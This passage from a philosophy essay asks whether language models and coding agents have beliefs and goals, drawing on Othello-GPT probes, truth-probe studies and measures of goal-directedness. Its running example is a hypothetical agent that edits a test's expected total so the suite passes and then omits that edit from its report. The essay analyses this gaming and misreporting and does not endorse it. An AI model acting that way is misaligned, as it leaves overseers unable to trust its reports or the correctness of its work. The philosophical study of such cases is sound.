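A belief must at least represent something, and it is hard to show that a model trained on the internet represents the world, because it may just be repeating what it has read. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she flips them to her colour, so one move can change squares on the far side of the board.

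Li and colleagues trained a small language model, called Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games written as lists such as F5 D6 C3 D3. They gave it no rules and didn't tell it that there was a board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up on a version of the same model, notes that this version's training games consisted of random legal moves. Learning which moves are legal would therefore help it predict the next move, but learning which are good would not. There are far too many possible games to memorise, yet Othello-GPT gave legal moves a high probability.

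It could have done this by picking up patterns in the lists. To test whether it had worked out the position on the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information off a model's activations. Given only the activations from partway through a game, the probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

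Goldstein and Levinstein explain why this result isn't enough. The activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to work out the position. In that case, only the probe would represent where the discs were.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations partway through the model's computation so that they encoded a different colour for a square. The model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no legal game can reach, which could not have been in the training data. The researchers also tested the model on unfamiliar openings. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when all games with one particular opening move were left out of the training data, the model did equally well on those games.

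The follow-up found that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The board can be read in this form with a linear probe, which only multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds them up, and so can do little to work out the position itself. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features.

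But the model may not reason about the board as a person would. Goldstein and Levinstein report a 2024 investigation suggesting that it relies on a patchwork of thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. One rule might be that if a player holds D4 and has just taken B4, an opposing disc on C4 has changed colour. The interventions still show that the model uses its representation of the board. However, Goldstein and Levinstein accept that such a system may be less like a mind, because it doesn't apply a few rules to its representations in pursuit of a goal.

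### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. There is evidence that models trained on ordinary text meet most of these conditions.

The least demanding condition for belief is that a system's internal states carry information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that P only if P is certain given that state and suitable background conditions. Others require only that the state make P more probable. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations that Llama-2 models computed for the names of places and events. The probes recovered locations that closely matched a real map, and dates in roughly the right order. This is impressive for a model that has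 only seen text, but the condition is easy to meet, since even a thermometer carries information about the temperature.

Fodor required representations to have causal powers as well. The interventions on Othello-GPT are the clearest evidence that a model's representations have them, and the same method works for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit the supposed representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes the more likely word, the model was using that representation.

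Fodor also required representations to support familiar patterns of reasoning. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 a story in which Jane, who needs to wipe up a spill, attaches a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick, and John later presses it against another spill. They varied why Jane made the object, its structure, and what John did with it, and asked GPT-4 whether it was a mop. A theory of how people use words like "mop" predicts that the maker's purpose matters less than the object's structure and use, and GPT-4's answers followed this pattern. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 contained a causal model of mops, since they had seen only its answers. Later research examined the internal workings of another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that it combined separately stored facts to reach an answer.

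Some philosophers think that representations must share the structure of what they represent, as distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3 on grids of zeros containing a single 1. After a few examples of grids labelled with northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could also label southerly and westerly ones. It could still do this when the researchers rotated all the directions, so that the words no longer had their usual meanings. GPT-3 seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, so that a few examples were enough to connect all of them to the grid.

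Finally, a state may need the right history to count as a representation. A toad has a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and on one view this state represents them because responding to them helped the toad's ancestors catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can serve the same role as evolution, since it keeps weights that reduce the penalty. Training doesn't depend on random mutation as evolution does, but they think this makes no difference to what a state is for.

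An experiment they cite elsewhere, to show that models do more than memorise, illustrates selection well. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition as it works on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first, the network got all its training sums right and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it was accurate on sums it had not been trained on, because it had replaced its memorised answers with a method nobody had designed, which places the numbers on a circle and adds them there.

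Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a robot vacuum cleaner satisfies some of these conditions to some degree, though they think language models satisfy them much better. I accept their conclusion about representation. It doesn't yet show that language models have beliefs, because a model that represents Anna's cup as blue could meet all five conditions without believing that it is blue.

### From representation to belief

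Belief also requires that the model take the content to be true and rely on it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to generate text.

With people, there is a way to measure degrees of belief without looking inside. Suppose I pay a forecaster by the Brier score. If she announces probability *x* for a claim, she gets 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her actual degree of belief is *p*, her expected payment works out at

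1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what the forecaster announces, and it is zero when *x* equals *p*. If she wants money, she therefore does best by announcing exactly what she believes. But a language model can't collect the money, and it is unclear whether the model would want it.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting a representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They expect models to meet each to some degree.

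Accuracy requires that what we read off the model be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. If we want to explain a model's success by its beliefs, many of those beliefs need to be true. But accuracy alone is a poor guide. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. It fell even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

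One criticism of truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (also published in a shorter version, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*) is that a probe learns whatever separates the true sentences from the false ones in its training data. Many properties other than truth can do this, such as "accepted by the scientific community" or "true and easy to check online". Adding negations to the data eliminates some of these alternatives but not all of them. Claims that are true but not generally accepted, or accepted but false, are often disputed, so researchers can't label them for training.

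Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and it should believe "the cup is to the right of the dog" as strongly as "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without labelling the sentences true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes also failed on negations. Coherence is not enough to identify a model's beliefs, because its representation of what most Westerners believe, or of what is true in some imaginary world, can be coherent too.

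Uniformity requires the same way of reading the model to work across subjects, from cities to numbers to job candidates. This is mainly for our benefit, because it would let us train a probe on questions we can answer and then use it on ones we can't. Early evidence was discouraging, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

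The standard of use requires that the representation guide what the model does, in the way a belief would. Information that a probe can read may have no influence on an agent's actions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers edited the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to encode falsehood, and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence that it had been relying on a belief about umbrellas. We would still need to know the model's goals to say what a belief should lead it to do, because true beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker.

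Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested large models against all four standards. The heads are attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The models scored well on accuracy, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. These results are much stronger than those of the early probes, and they make it reasonable to say that large models have something belief-like. But the moderate coherence matters, because the early probes failed on negations and rewordings.

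### Beliefs that cannot change

Grace Helton has argued that one doesn't believe what one can't revise. As Goldstein and Levinstein present it, the argument runs:

1. If you believe something, you ought to change your mind when you meet strong evidence against it.
2. You ought to do something only if you are able to do it.
3. So you believe something only if you are able to change your mind about it when you meet strong evidence against it.

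A language model's weights don't normally change after training. If this means that the model can no longer revise anything, it has no beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from the text they are processing. A model that gets Marie Curie's nationality wrong may get it right after reading examples that give Einstein's and Gandhi's, because it has learned what kind of answer the user wants. They cite a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2 learned from such examples much as an ideal reasoner using probability theory would.

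*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes what happens inside a model during this kind of learning. To see what the researchers were looking for, suppose someone keeps tossing one of two coins and sometimes secretly swaps them. One coin is fair and the other lands heads three times in four. If you start with even odds, seeing one head raises the probability of the loaded coin to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6. If there is a one in ten chance of a swap before the next toss, the probability then falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. An ideal observer would repeat these steps after every toss, and researchers call her current probabilities a belief state.

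In the study, researchers gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols from 40 processes with hidden states like these. For each sequence, they trained a linear probe to read the belief state from the activations at 1,000 positions and tested it on another 4,000. The probes did well, and better than probes for shuffled or random belief states.

The models seem to keep track of more than which symbol is likely to come next. The coin example can't show this, because the probability of heads is 0.5 plus a quarter of the probability that the coin is loaded, so no linear probe could distinguish the two probabilities. But in some processes the belief state contains more than the next symbol's probabilities, and there the probes recovered more as well. The extra amount was larger where theory says it should be.

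A "belief state" in this technical sense need not be a belief, and predicting symbols is very different from repairing software. But a trained model's activations can change in response to evidence, even though its weights don't. The worry based on Helton's argument, that nothing in a trained model can change in this way, is therefore false.

The change normally disappears when the run ends. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget things too. A closer comparison is someone with severe amnesia who can't form new long-term memories. If she learns in the morning that the shop has moved, she believes it that morning, even if she has to learn it again the next day. A generative agent's scaffold, which a bare model lacks, may also store a correction in a notes file and show it to the model in the next run.

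Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that Helton's argument might still rule out the standing beliefs stored in a model's weights but allow those that appear in its activations during a run. I think we should apply her condition to each claim separately. A coding agent that reads a tax table and corrects its figure for an invoice can revise what it thinks about the invoice. If no evidence could change its assumption that tests are always right, then on Helton's view that assumption isn't a belief, even though it affects everything the agent does.

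### Answers that change with the wording

A believer must be able to change its mind, but it shouldn't do so just because someone rephrases a question. The instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein therefore casts doubt on whether generative agents have beliefs, as well as whether they have goals. Treating each session as a new agent doesn't solve this problem when the answers differ within a single run.

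Different answers to two questions don't always show that a belief has changed. The model may have understood the questions differently, or given an answer it didn't believe. In other cases, what the model has learned seems to depend on the wording. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to recognise that B is A. If a model can name someone's mother but can't name that woman's son, it may have learned a sentence rather than the fact the sentence states.

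A model's stated confidence can be misleading too. Developers often check that a model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the claims to which it gives 70 per cent confidence are true. A model that gives 70 per cent confidence to every statement in a quiz is perfectly calibrated on that quiz if 70 per cent of the statements are true. But if it would also give 70 per cent confidence to the negation of every statement, its confidence is incoherent and makes no sense as a degree of belief. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested for coherence directly and found that widely used ways of estimating a model's confidence systematically violate it, even when they look well calibrated.

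It is also hard to tell whether a model has kept its view as a conversation goes on, since a changed answer may just be a corrected mistake. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. The model's problem-solving skill therefore doesn't affect the result, and they can check whether its beliefs stay consistent as the text grows longer.

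Pressure from a user can also make it hard to tell what a model believes. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) use persuasive conversations to test whether models hold on to what they have said. The word "stated" is important because a model that gives up a correct answer after the user has repeated "are you sure?" four times may have lost the belief, or may only be humouring the user. We could find out by seeing what it does next. An agent that agrees with the programmer that a function is safe to delete, but makes a backup copy first, probably hasn't changed its mind.

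This doesn't mean that an agent's beliefs must be perfectly consistent, since people's aren't either. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs* that a standard of rational belief is useful even though nobody fully meets it, because it lets us specify where an agent falls short. For instance, it might make sense to attribute beliefs to an agent about the files it has just read, but not about a subject on which its answer depends on who is asking.

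### Does the coding agent believe that the code works?

If the coding agent believes anything, it believes that the test suite passes. It ran the suite, read the result and stopped working on the problem, and it would presumably start again if a later run showed a failure. Its report that all tests pass is therefore probably sincere. But the agent didn't report that the program is correct, and the record of the run contains evidence that it isn't. The agent tried several times to reach the original total before it changed the test.

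A truth probe could easily give the wrong answer here, for the same reason that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negations. Code that passes its tests usually works, so a probe trained on typical projects might detect only that the tests pass, and researchers might mistake this for the agent's belief that the program is correct. Researchers would have to include faulty programs that pass bad tests and correct programs that fail them. They should also check that the probe gives opposite readings for "the total is rounded correctly" and "there is a rounding fault".

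They could then look at how the supposed belief affects what the agent does. Suppose the programmer asks it to add up a year's invoices, and the sum comes out slightly lower than the tax office's figure. An agent that believes the program is correct will look for a mistake in the tax office's data, and one that believes the program is faulty will go back to the rounding code. If editing the activations switches the agent from one course to the other, they have good evidence that they have found the belief.

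The programmer could also say that the test suite no longer needs to pass and ask what the invoice really comes to. If the agent accepted 107.09 only to finish the job, it should drop that figure, as Gemini dropped its role as a secret service agent. If it sticks to 107.09 and can point to a mistake in the original test, it probably believes the program is correct and made the edit as an honest correction.

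Without evidence of this kind, we shouldn't say that the agent believes the code works. It may have had no opinion about this, since an agent can change a number in a file without deciding whether the number is right.

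## Whether generative agents have goals of their own

Even if the coding agent had no opinion about whether 107.09 was right, it was presumably after something when it changed the test. The programmer had told it to make the test suite pass, so it may seem obvious what that was. However, people use the word "goal" for at least four different things:

- The training objective is what the developers' software scored while it was adjusting the model's weights. For a coding agent, it may include whether a set of tests passed.
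- The instruction is the text that the user typed, in this case a request to make the suite pass.
- The best-explaining goal is the one that an observer would ascribe to the agent to predict what it does next.
- A desire is a state of the agent. Interpretationists count the best-explaining goal as a desire, while representationalists ask for a suitable inner state as well.

What an agent was trained to do, what it is instructed to do and what it aims to do can differ within a single run. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests may instead aim for something that usually accompanied passing, such as a satisfied user. An agent can also ignore its instruction.

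Whether a goal is the agent's *own* is a further question, and people mean different things by it. Some require that the goal originate in the agent, others that it outlast the task or that the agent have something at stake if it fails. A goal can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, a monk may keep a vow for life even though he took it from a rule that somebody else wrote.

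### The argument from needs

Frankish argues that language models have a great many beliefs but almost no desires. He adopts Dennett's interpretationism because it gives the models the best chance of counting as having minds. He asked ChatGPT questions about the novelist Balzac, including where a fan should go to see the town where Balzac married. Anyone who assumed that the model believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv could have predicted its replies. By this standard, the model has millions of beliefs.

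The argument about desires runs roughly like this:

1. When we interpret a system, we should ascribe the desires that it ought to have, given its needs.
2. Living things have needs because they must keep themselves alive and reproduce, and social animals can't do this without cooperating. A language model does neither and gains nothing by informing or warning anyone.
3. So we have no grounds for saying that it wants to inform or warn us.
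4. Still, we predict its replies best by treating it as a speaker, and a speaker must have some reason for speaking.
5. The most economical reason to ascribe is a desire to play a game in which the moves are suitable replies.

Frankish calls this the chat game. It has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to answer as a cooperative human speaker would. He takes the rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give enough information, say what they have evidence for, stay relevant and speak clearly. A user can adjust the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. Frankish compares the player to a chess computer, which doesn't enjoy winning but is easiest to predict if we suppose it wants to play chess. Any other desire the model has is a means to making its next move. Frankish therefore calls language models "cognitively rich but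 conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means having to do with wanting.

Frankish thinks it would be much less useful to interpret a model as wanting to predict the next word, even though training rewards it for doing so. To predict the replies about Balzac from that desire, we would have to ascribe to the model detailed beliefs about which word sequences are likely, and then we might as well describe how it was designed.

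Frankish argues that we can't explain what people say just by supposing that they are playing the chat game, because their talk is connected to a great deal that they do without words. Someone who says she would like some tea, for example, also fills the kettle. We need to ascribe many desires to people to make sense of everything they say and do.

The trouble with this argument is that a chess computer has no needs either. If needs were the only basis for ascribing desires, neither the computer nor the player of the chat game would have any desires. Frankish ascribes a desire to each because doing so helps to predict what the system was built or trained to do. That is a good reason for an interpretationist, but it has nothing to do with needs. His case against richer desires therefore has to rest on the claim that ascribing them would not improve our predictions. This may be true of a chatbot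 that answers questions about Balzac, but it may not be true of a system that does other things.

### When a reply changes a file

Frankish uses "language model" to mean one connected to a chatbot, not an agent with tools. He explicitly excludes nonverbal moves, such as bringing somebody an object, from the chat game. The coding agent searches folders, runs programs and changes files, and these actions are connected to what it says much as filling the kettle is connected to asking for tea. His own standard therefore gives us a reason to ascribe more desires to the agent than to the chatbot.

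An interpreter looks for the description that best predicts what the whole system does, even if the model only writes text and the scaffold does everything else. A person's brain only sends signals along nerves, and we don't conclude that people want nothing except to send signals. If someone locks the test file, we can predict what the agent will do much better from a desire for the tests to pass than from a desire to reply cooperatively. Frankish preferred the chat game to next-word prediction for a similar reason.

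He could answer that the agent wants the tests to pass only because a cooperative reply to this user requires it. This is reasonable, since he allows desires that serve the game. But he would then have to give up the idea that the agent has few desires. He would be claiming that it has many, about files and invoice totals, and that all of them derive from one desire.

We can test that claim. A cooperative speaker who had changed the expected total would say so, because that is what the programmer most needs to know. The agent's report that all tests pass was true but left this out, which makes it a bad move in the chat game. If agents regularly kept quiet about such edits while taking great care to make the tests pass, a desire for passing tests would predict their behaviour better than a desire to chat well. If they stopped making such edits whenever the user mentioned wanting a program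 that works, the chat-game hypothesis would look more plausible. Frankish says that models sometimes break the rules of the game, especially the rule about truth. But if we count every breach as bad play, the hypothesis no longer predicts how agents will behave.

Tool use doesn't show that agents want as wide a range of things as people do. A programmer who repairs invoices all day also goes home and sees her friends, but nearly everything we see a coding agent do serves a task that somebody gave it.

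### Borrowed goals

Goldstein and Levinstein are impressed by agents with tools. Coding agents divide an objective into parts, write and debug code across several files, and try again when a plan fails. They often write out a plan in bullet points and then follow it. An interpretationist would naturally describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons to doubt that description.

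One objection is that a user sets the agent's goals, so ascribing desires to the agent may explain nothing that the instruction doesn't. But an employee's goals often come from someone else too. If a manager tells a bookkeeper to reconcile the accounts by Friday, the bookkeeper may spend the week wanting the accounts to balance, and this desire explains why he stays late, even if he would never have thought of reconciling them himself.

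The bookkeeper also had reasons to take on the task. He wants his salary, likes his manager or cares about doing the job well, and he could have refused. The agent took on its task because training disposed it to do what users ask. A sceptic can say that this is nothing like the bookkeeper's reasons, but whether the disposition is a desire to help or only a habit is the question we started with. We can't answer it by pointing out that the instruction came from someone else.

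We learn more by asking whether the instruction alone predicts what the agent does. "Make the test suite pass" doesn't mention changing the expected total, and the programmer would have objected to that change. If we can predict such choices only by saying what the agent is trying to achieve, the desire we ascribe explains something the instruction doesn't.

Goldstein and Levinstein's next doubt is about how briefly current agents last. Each session starts without the beliefs formed in earlier ones, so beliefs don't accumulate as we would expect in a genuine believer. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare the GPT models with Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*. Leonard can't form new memories, so he writes down his goals and the steps towards them so he can go on acting. Barandiaran and Almendros think the notes restore some of the agency he lost to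 amnesia.

Leonard clearly wants revenge, and he wanted it before he read this morning's notes. But he can't pursue a year-long project without help. A lack of memory therefore limits how long an agent's goals can last, but it doesn't prevent the agent from having goals. An agent's weights also preserve its dispositions from one run to the next, as Leonard's character survived his injury. Many agents now have notes too, but they can still drift from their goals during long tasks.

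The most serious doubt arises because pretraining, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all influence what an agent does, and they can conflict without a clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on Raphaël Millière's argument that present methods of training models to behave well are shallow, in that they produce tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt rather than a capacity to think through conflicts between norms. If an apparent goal is really a collection of competing tendencies, there may be no coherent set of desires to ascribe to the agent.

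An employee's goals also come from several sources. A bookkeeper has his manager's orders, his professional training and what his mother taught him about honesty, and he may never have ranked them. When his manager asks him to hide a loss, he can see that her order conflicts with the other two, and if he refuses on Monday, we expect him to refuse on Tuesday when she asks more politely. If his answer depended on whether she said "hide" or "leave out", we would begin to doubt that he cared about honesty at all.

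We could use this comparison to check an agent by presenting it with the same conflict between passing the test suite and informing the programmer in fifty different wordings. If it told the programmer about the fault in nearly every case, we could reasonably say that it prioritized informing the programmer. If its choice changed with details that ought not to matter, Goldstein and Levinstein's doubt would be justified for that agent, whatever we think about bookkeepers.

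### Agents that make their own norms

Barandiaran and Almendros demand more than a stable set of priorities. They say that the mainstream view in cognitive science, on which thinking is the processing of representations, could comfortably count language models as agents. But they reject that view in favour of embodied and enactive theories, which explain minds by the way living bodies maintain themselves and deal with their surroundings. They set three conditions for autonomous agency:

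- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its environment.
- Normativity: some things are good or bad for the system because of how it sustains itself, so its norms come from its own activity.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does, and regulates its dealings with its environment according to those norms.

Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism produces the membrane that separates it from the surrounding water. Because it must keep producing it to stay alive, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, and it moves in a way that gets it more sugar. A hospital patient also benefits when a nurse turns her over, but that movement isn't her action because she isn't its source.

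According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. People maintain it, developers choose the function that training minimises, and nothing it does puts it at risk. It responds when prompted. Its text has the structure of purposeful writing because it learned from text written by people with purposes, but the model does not care whether it achieves anything.

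In support, they observe that a model can often find an error in its earlier answer when asked to check it, but doesn't notice the error until then. This was a good point about chatbots. The coding agent, however, runs the tests, finds that one still fails and tries again without being told that its repair didn't work. Barandiaran and Almendros anticipate part of this, since they accept that memory, planning and tools make a model somewhat less reactive. They would add that the tests, and the demand that the code pass them, still come from outside the agent.

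The requirement that an agent sustain itself is hard to apply even to people. Someone on hunger strike acts for a goal that threatens her survival, so her goal can't be good for her in the sense that sugar is good for a bacterium. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a person is also a network of habits that maintains itself through what the person does, and that a philosopher's goals come partly from being a philosopher. The hunger striker could be preserving an identity of this kind.

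But this answer weakens the argument against machines. If habits can play the part of metabolism, a system doesn't need to be alive to meet the conditions, and the question is whether its activity shapes and preserves its own ways of acting. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory does badly by this standard. An agent that writes notes on how it likes to work, reads them in its next run and revises them does slightly better. It would still be far from a person, since it would carry on as before if somebody deleted the notes.

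Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want conditions that an artefact could meet without being alive or conscious. They model agents on people and the higher animals, and begin with the idea that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on three factors, which its own actions change in turn:

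- its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways in which it can act, which it can extend;
- its external environment.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that an agent's first goals can come from somebody else. On their view, every system that acts by itself needs something to set it going, whether a programmer or nature supplied it. The system is an agent because it develops new goals while pursuing the old ones. A capuchin monkey that wants food learns to open things with a stone, and may then start trying to crack open every object it finds. Some octopuses learn that they catch more when they hunt with certain fish, and might then set out to find those fish.

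They apply this model to two systems. Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues built around GPT-4, can search the web, read technical documents, run code and control laboratory equipment. When told to carry out a chemical reaction, it looked up the conditions, calculated the quantities and operated the devices. But it kept no memory from one experiment to the next and had only those four tools, so van Lier and Muñoz-Gil consider it closer to a tool than an agent. They think a case can be made that the characters of Smallville are genuine agents inside their simulation, because each has a history of its own that affects its plans, and those who heard about the Valentine's Day party made plans that nobody had written for them. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a system with this kind of memory and Coscientist's tools, and able to add to those tools, could be an agent in our world.

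By this standard, a coding agent that keeps notes between runs and writes new scripts for itself may already qualify, depending on what counts as a new goal. When the agent decides to repair the rounding function, it has a goal that the programmer didn't mention, but it will drop this goal as soon as the test suite passes. The monkey's interest in cracking things open is different because it no longer depends on any particular meal. To find the same in a coding agent, we would look for something it learned to do for one user's task and kept doing when the task no longer required it.

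Van Lier's earlier paper, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, raises a doubt about this kind of independence. In some laboratories, an AI system now forms hypotheses, designs experiments and has robots carry them out. One could call this autonomy, but one could also call it higher-level automation, because people chose the methods and the narrow range of questions. Van Lier doesn't decide between these descriptions, and the same uncertainty applies to a coding agent that chooses its own subgoals but never its own project.

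### Goals from reward

Learning from reward offers another way to answer the demand that goals come from the agent itself. Developers choose what to reward, but the system discovers by acting what brings the reward, and this changes how it acts afterwards. Patrick Butlin develops a similar account in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), arguing that artificial systems that learn from reward meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He also argues that those that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons.

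Psychologists make a related distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour. To test for it, an experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for food and then makes the food worthless to it, for instance by letting it eat its fill. A rat that presses out of habit keeps pressing for a while, whereas a rat that presses to get the food presses less because it no longer wants the food. Both rats learned from reward, but the value of the outcome controls only the second rat's behaviour.

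We can ask the same question about the coding agent. If the programmer says that the suite no longer matters and the agent still changes the test's expected total, training has probably given it a habit of making failing tests pass. If it leaves the test alone, its earlier behavior depended on whether a passing suite mattered.

This account fits generative agents fairly well because they are trained partly by reinforcement learning. That training also weakens Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that a language model is not the product of its own activity, since the model's outputs, and the scores they receive, determine how its weights change. But this learning normally stops before anyone uses the agent, whereas a rat keeps learning from its own experience.

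Reward also leaves the agent's goal unclear. If an agent was trained using a program that scored only whether tests passed, it may have come to want working code, passing tests or a high score, and it would have behaved much the same during training in each case. An account of goals based on learning therefore needs evidence of what the agent does when it can achieve one of these outcomes without the others.

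Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons, so a coding agent could score high on planning and low on autonomy. This seems a better description than either "agent" or "not an agent". It also leaves open whether the agent was trying to make the tests pass, even if Barandiaran and Almendros are right about autonomy.

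### How goal-directed is a mouse?

If a goal is whatever best predicts a system's behaviour, we should be able to measure how well a particular goal predicts it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. Its main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

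We first predict the mouse's movements without ascribing a goal to it, by giving each direction a probability of one half. We score each prediction by taking the natural logarithm of the probability we gave to the direction the mouse took. Here the score is always ln 0.5, or about −0.69.

Next, we suppose that the mouse wants the cheese. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. We don't want to assume that only a perfect mouse can have a goal, so we let its competence vary with a number β, and predict that it will move towards the cheese with probability

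e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

When β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it makes fewer mistakes. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + ½), or 0.8, that the mouse goes toward the cheese. The average score is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, which is 0.19 better than predicting random movement. This difference is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always found the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions.

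The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the result was to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

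This correction matters for the coding agent. Suppose it can't find the rounding fault and must either change the test or report the failure, and it changes the test in 80 per cent of runs. Without the correction, its goal-directedness is 0.19 both towards a passing suite and towards keeping the programmer informed, because the two goals are exact opposites in this choice. With the correction, the second figure becomes −0.19. If we looked only at runs in which the agent found the fault, both goals would favour the same repair, and the measure couldn't distinguish them.

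*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also objects to looking for goals among a model's internal states, because it is unclear which states should count as goals. The paper proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting systems.

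The invoice case supports part of this criticism. Someone has to decide which goals to compare and which of the agent's outputs count as choices, and the numbers depend on those decisions. MacDermott and colleagues extend their measure to cases where nobody knows the goal, but a researcher still has to specify a range of candidates. Once we have chosen two goals and a set of runs, though, which goal predicts the runs better is a matter of fact, so the results aren't subjective. We still can't get a single figure for how goal-directed the agent is, independent of any particular goal.

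### Trying and being able

An agent that fails to reach a goal may not have been trying, or may not have been able to do any better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a test to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities and resources to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

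(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with these capabilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, but every measurement is off by around a tenth of the block's height. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. With five blocks to choose from, the best pair averages 17.5. A model that is poor at estimating heights might be able to average at most 17. It would then score 1 for averaging 17, although taller towers are possible, and 0.75 for averaging 16.5, because it would have gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could gain over random choice.

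To find out what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For example, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, then used its errors to simulate how well it would choose in the larger task if its estimates there were just as accurate. Other tasks required models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build the towers. In the building tasks, one action in five went wrong at random, and the software sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

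The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models did not make full use of their capabilities, even on problems this small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have fallen short only when they had to gather information. The models often took too few measurements. Some could estimate heights well as a separate task but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower. Urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

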